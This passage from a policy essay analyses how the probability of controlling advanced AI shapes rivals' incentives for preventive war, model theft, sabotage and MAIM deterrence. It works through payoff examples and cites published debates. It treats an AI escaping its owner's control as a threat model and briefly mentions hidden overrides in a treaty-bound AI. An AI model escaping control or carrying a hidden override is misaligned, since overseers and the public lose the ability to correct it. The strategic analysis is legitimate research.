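The lagging state attacks because it expects the AI to obey its owner. If the AI had only a 20% chance of working as its owner wanted, and would otherwise be useless but harmless, the balance of power would probably stay as it was. Waiting would then be worth 50 plus an 80% chance of 450, or 410, so the lagging state would wait. In this example, it attacks once the chance that the AI works as its owner wanted, c, is above about 22%. An AI that could escape and harm everyone would give the lagging state a different reason to attack.

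A rival that is close behind can work faster instead of going to war. Better control makes this more attractive because an AI finished in haste is then less likely to escape. Katzke and Futerman think a close race might stay peaceful. They add that a rival would have no reason to attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, or if the leader could hide its project, though they doubt that anyone could hide something so large. A state that knows it can't catch up by working faster has to consider its other options, including war.

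### Stealing an obedient AI

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) judge that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that the theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

The value of the theft depends on whom the AI obeys. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, defeat by a rival's obedient AI −1 and loss of control −3. A world without the AI, or one in which both rivals have an obedient AI, is worth 0. If the stolen copy is as reliable as the original, theft turns a defeat into a draw whenever the AI obeys. It changes nothing when the AI escapes, because the disaster happens anyway. To the thief, the theft is therefore worth c, the probability of control, or 0.5 at 50% control and 0.9 at 90%.

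The copy may be less reliable than the original, however. If the builder controls its AI by confining it in a secure facility, the thief gets the AI without the facility. An intent-aligned AI is more useful to steal, because its willingness to follow orders is in the weights. The thief still has to make it follow new orders, perhaps by retraining it, which might damage whatever kept it safe. With the payoffs above, stealing an AI that works well for its builder is better than accepting defeat only if the thief has more than about a 67% chance of controlling its copy.

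A builder can't easily make its AI useless to thieves without also making it harder to correct, so a method of control that is easy to use and needs no special facility will help a thief as well as the owner.

The possibility of stealing AI models may also prevent a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of both disrupting its rivals' projects and stealing their best models. If so, making an American laboratory's models impossible to steal would protect the American lead but also make an attack on the laboratory more likely.

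### Sabotage to stop a project or to overtake it

A state might sabotage its rival to stop anyone from building the AI, or to finish first itself. Better control strengthens one of these motives and weakens the other. The table uses the same payoffs and assumes that sabotage always works, costs nothing and goes unpunished, and that both states are equally likely to keep control.

| Control probability (c) | Harm expected from a rival's obedient AI | Harm expected from an escaped AI | Gain if sabotage stops the AI altogether | Gain if sabotage lets the state finish first |
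|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.02 | 1.98 |

When control is poor, a state that sabotages its rival's AI project mostly wants to prevent a disaster, and it gains most if nobody builds the AI. Above 75% control, it gains more by taking the lead. A state that wrecked its rival's data centre at 50% control might then be content to sign a treaty, but at 99% it would have reason to keep building its own AI.

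In the table, better control also reduces the gain from stopping AI altogether, from 2.00 to 1.02, because defeat is less bad than catastrophe. If a government thought defeat was just as bad, the gain would be 3 at every level of control.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the basis of nuclear deterrence between the superpowers. Under MAIM, any state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation is meant to discourage the bid.

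A state would start covertly, using spies to find out what its rival was building and perhaps insiders or hackers to spoil a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling system, then bomb the data centre itself, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI.

In the income example, the leader gets 400 if its rival goes to war and 500 if the leader abandons the AI. If the leader believes the threat of war, it should stop developing the AI. The threat takes the place of the promise that the leader couldn't make.

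Hendrycks and colleagues base the threat on fear of both a controlled superintelligence and an escaped one. With the payoffs in the table, fear of an escaped AI accounts for three-quarters of the reason to stop a rival with a 50% chance of controlling its AI, and about 3% when that chance is 99%.

The two fears also affect different countries. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it handed AI research over to AI, because loss of control would threaten them too. Britain might press an American government to halt work on an AI that could escape, but it has much less to fear from one that obeys American orders. As control improved, the threat to the leader's project would come mainly from its enemies.

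### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and China might never see a step that clearly justified an attack. The United States could hide a data centre or spread training across many sites. Sabotage might fail, or delay the project for only a few months.

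Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a clear enough line, which they call an intelligence recursion: the point at which a large number of AIs do AI research without human help. In *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, David Abecassis objects that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. The possible speed of a recursion is a serious difficulty for MAIM, because the faster the recursion, the more decisive the lead and the less time a rival has to stop it.

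Wildeford and Delaney also think that AI attacks could be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since sabotage works by breaking the project. That is true of the sabotage itself, but a government that couldn't tell whether China or Russia had wrecked its data centre might retaliate against the wrong one.

Another objection is that the threat may not be credible. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than attack. Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM by using similar American statements to argue that vague threats can deter. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody has said exactly how bad an attack would have to be to bring a nuclear response.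 But their example suggests that a vague American threat might also deter the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it destroyed, so it may as well carry on. Suppose the rival in the income example uses quiet sabotage instead of war, and the sabotage works 60% of the time. If it works, the states go back to splitting the income and the leader gets 500; if it fails, the leader gets 950. Carrying on is then worth 680 on average, compared with 500 for stopping, so the rival would have to impose a further loss of more than 180 to deter the leader. If the AI had only a 20% chance of working and was otherwise harmless, a loss of more than 36 would be enough. Reliable control therefore makes a leader harder to deter.

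Hendrycks and Khoja say that even if MAIM didn't stop every bid for dominance, it would still be useful if it made a determined leader spend money protecting its data centres or choose a slower and safer way to build its AI. If a leader fortified its project and ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended.

Wildeford and Delaney say the United States could refuse to accept MAIM. It could harden its data centres, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation. This would be risky but would preserve the chance of a decisive victory. That chance is worth more if the AI will obey, so progress on control would probably strengthen the people in Washington who favoured this plan.

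### Whether leaders would really attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examine what would push a state towards a preventive attack, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. According to Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, they find that the danger is greatest if leaders believe in powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how much AI could change the world may make an attack more likely, but saying nothing leaves officials unprepared.

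Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project. China and the United States also seem unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as training a computer program. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so a race could also make the dispute over the island more dangerous.

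Countries have responded differently to rivals' nuclear weapons programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Neither Iraq nor China could have retaliated with nuclear weapons at the time. A leader in the AI race probably could, so the American decision not to attack China is the more informative case.

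However, this disbelief might not last. A general who watched an AI plan a complicated operation and carry it out exactly as ordered would find the technology much harder to dismiss than if it kept going wrong. Progress on control could therefore end the complacency that now makes an attack unlikely.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its own AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. A state that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack beforehand, but governments would have to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented yet.

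### Simulated crises

Nobody has seen a real crisis of this kind, but people have acted one out in a role-playing game called *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game held over four years. Players act as governments and leading AI companies, choosing policies and developing technology, while trained facilitators run the game.

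Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races were destabilising in their games, and that players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a lot, which would make sense if theft were the quickest way to catch up. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

These are the impressions of people who ran the games, some of whom helped create *Intelligence Rising*. The players weren't heads of state, and the designers decided in advance how AI would develop and what it could do. The games are better evidence of what intelligent people think of trying than of how often governments would try it. The impressions fit the results of the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players who were behind tended to take more risks, though that evidence was weak too.

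Neither study shows whether control changes how lagging teams behave. To find out, someone would have to run the same crisis many times, telling some of these teams that their rival's AI was reliable and others that it might escape. If the argument in the income example is right, the first group should try harder to steal and overtake, while the second should push harder for a halt.

### Whether a clearer race would be calmer

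Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of a RAND volume written with colleagues, argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states don't know what their rivals can do or what they intend. Similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. If AGI came quickly, and governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use, there would be less time in which mistakes could happen.

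She also thinks AGI could help. A government considering a blockade could use it to forecast how the other side would react, and rivals who used similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other. She proposes that governments and companies build their own systems and agree on common ways to test them, rather than rely on a single system under the United Nations.

Kreps bases her case on clarity and transparency, and she doesn't claim that obedient AI is calming in itself. Control still matters to her case because a forecast is useful only if the AI reports honestly. She acknowledges that AGI might still make errors that could compound and cause escalation, and she wants armed forces to prepare for them early. But a rival might suspect that the owner of an obedient AI had told it to produce forecasts that made resistance look hopeless, so the rival would trust only a system it had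 built or inspected itself.

In the same volume, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, takes the opposite view that the speed itself is the danger. Kreps accepts that transparency could put a state at a disadvantage if its rival stayed secretive.

The commitment problem is a harder objection. In the income example, both states know exactly how strong they are, when the AI will be finished and how well it will work, and they still go to war. Better information prevents wars that start by mistake, but it doesn't reassure a state that correctly expects to lose everything in a year, and that state can use the information to decide when to strike.

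### When a rival would believe an offer to share

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want the leader to offer other countries a share of AI's benefits. Reliable control would make this offer more valuable, because a winner whose AI had escaped would have nothing to share.

In the income example, a promise to keep splitting the income evenly is worth accepting if the lagging state thinks the leader is at least 78% likely to keep it. If the leader promises 70 a year instead of 50, the threshold falls to about 56%. If AI raised the income to 1,000 a year, the leader would need to give up only about 4% of it, or 39 a year, to match what the lagging state expects from war.

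A promise is easier to believe when the leader gives up little by keeping it, but a leader that could take the last 4% without consequences might still do so. The rival needs some way to make breaking the promise harmful to the leader. If the rival's nuclear weapons still work, as Fearon expects, the leader can't safely take everything. The rival might also control something the leader needs, such as a chip factory. Delivering some benefits early also helps, because a leader that let its rival use its AI systems and trained the rival's scientists before finishing the superintelligence could not easily take all of that back.

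Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might allow countries to make binding commitments. One way would be to train the leader's AI to honour a treaty and refuse any order to break it. Better alignment methods would make this more practical, because the AI would have to follow the treaty as dependably as it would otherwise follow its owner's instructions. But the leader would have to give up some control, because an AI that always obeys its government would break the treaty if the government changed its mind.

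The rival's inspectors would also need to confirm that nobody had hidden an override in the AI and that the leader wasn't training a second, fully obedient one elsewhere. They would have to do this before the AI was complete, while their own government could still act on what they found. A leader that turned them away might only be protecting its military secrets, but its rival would have to plan for the possibility that the leader meant to break its word.
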